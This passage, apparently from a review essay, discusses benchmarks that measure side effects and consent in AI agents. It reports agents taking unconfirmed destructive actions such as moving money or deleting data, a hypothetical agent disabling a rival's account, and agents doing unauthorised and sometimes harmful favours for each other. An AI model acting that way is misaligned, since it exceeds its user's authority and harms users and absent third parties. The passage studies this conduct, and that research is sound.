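An unrequested change isn't necessarily a loss or a wrong. If the colleague pays twice, she loses money. If she notices the duplicate, she loses only a few seconds, but somebody has still asked her for money she doesn't owe. Hearing a song twice is hardly a setback and wrongs nobody. If the bakery's owner *asks* the agent to disable the rival's account, the change is requested but still wrongs the rival. These checks measure whether the agent stayed within its task, which is close to the definition of a side effect. Abrich suggests adding the comparison of end states to the reward as a penalty, but this would protect outsiders only from changes the user hadn't requested.

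Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, come closer to measuring consent. Their test world labels every tool by whether it only calculates, reads data, makes a correctable change or does something irreversible. The last kind, which they call *destructive*, includes deleting data, contacting people and moving money. An agent must get the user's confirmation before any destructive action, must not repeat a change if that would create a duplicate, and must read data before changing it. It also fails if it changes anything outside its goal.

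Qwen3-4B, a small model, took 94 destructive actions without confirmation in 498 office tasks. Further training on such tasks eliminated them, but the habit of asking for confirmation carried over poorly to new tools. In 547 online-shopping tasks, the original model took seven unconfirmed destructive actions, while five versions trained on correct examples took between 19 and 64 each. Another version, trained on pairs of good and bad actions, took five. But it completed 67% of the tasks, compared with 84% for a version that had the same amount of extra training without the bad examples.

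This test can fail an agent that has caused no loss. If two contacts have the same first name, the agent must ask which one the user means, and guessing counts as a failure even if the guess is correct. An unconfirmed purchase is a violation even if the user would have agreed to it. Both cases resemble harmless wrongs. Permission given in advance also counts under the test, so an agent may cancel a meeting straight away if the user has said there is no need to ask.

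But only the user's consent counts. Under these labels, the bakery's agent would have to ask before buying flour, because that moves money, but not before reading the rival's order book. Disabling the rival's account would count as a correctable change if the agent could restore it later, so the agent would only have to read the account's settings first. The sabotage would still fail as a change outside the goal, unless the user had asked for it.

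A penalty on losses may also leave most unauthorised conduct in place. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) penalised harm to absent parties. The harmful share of the favours that agents did for each other fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the rate of unauthorised favours fell only from 77.5% to 70.5%.
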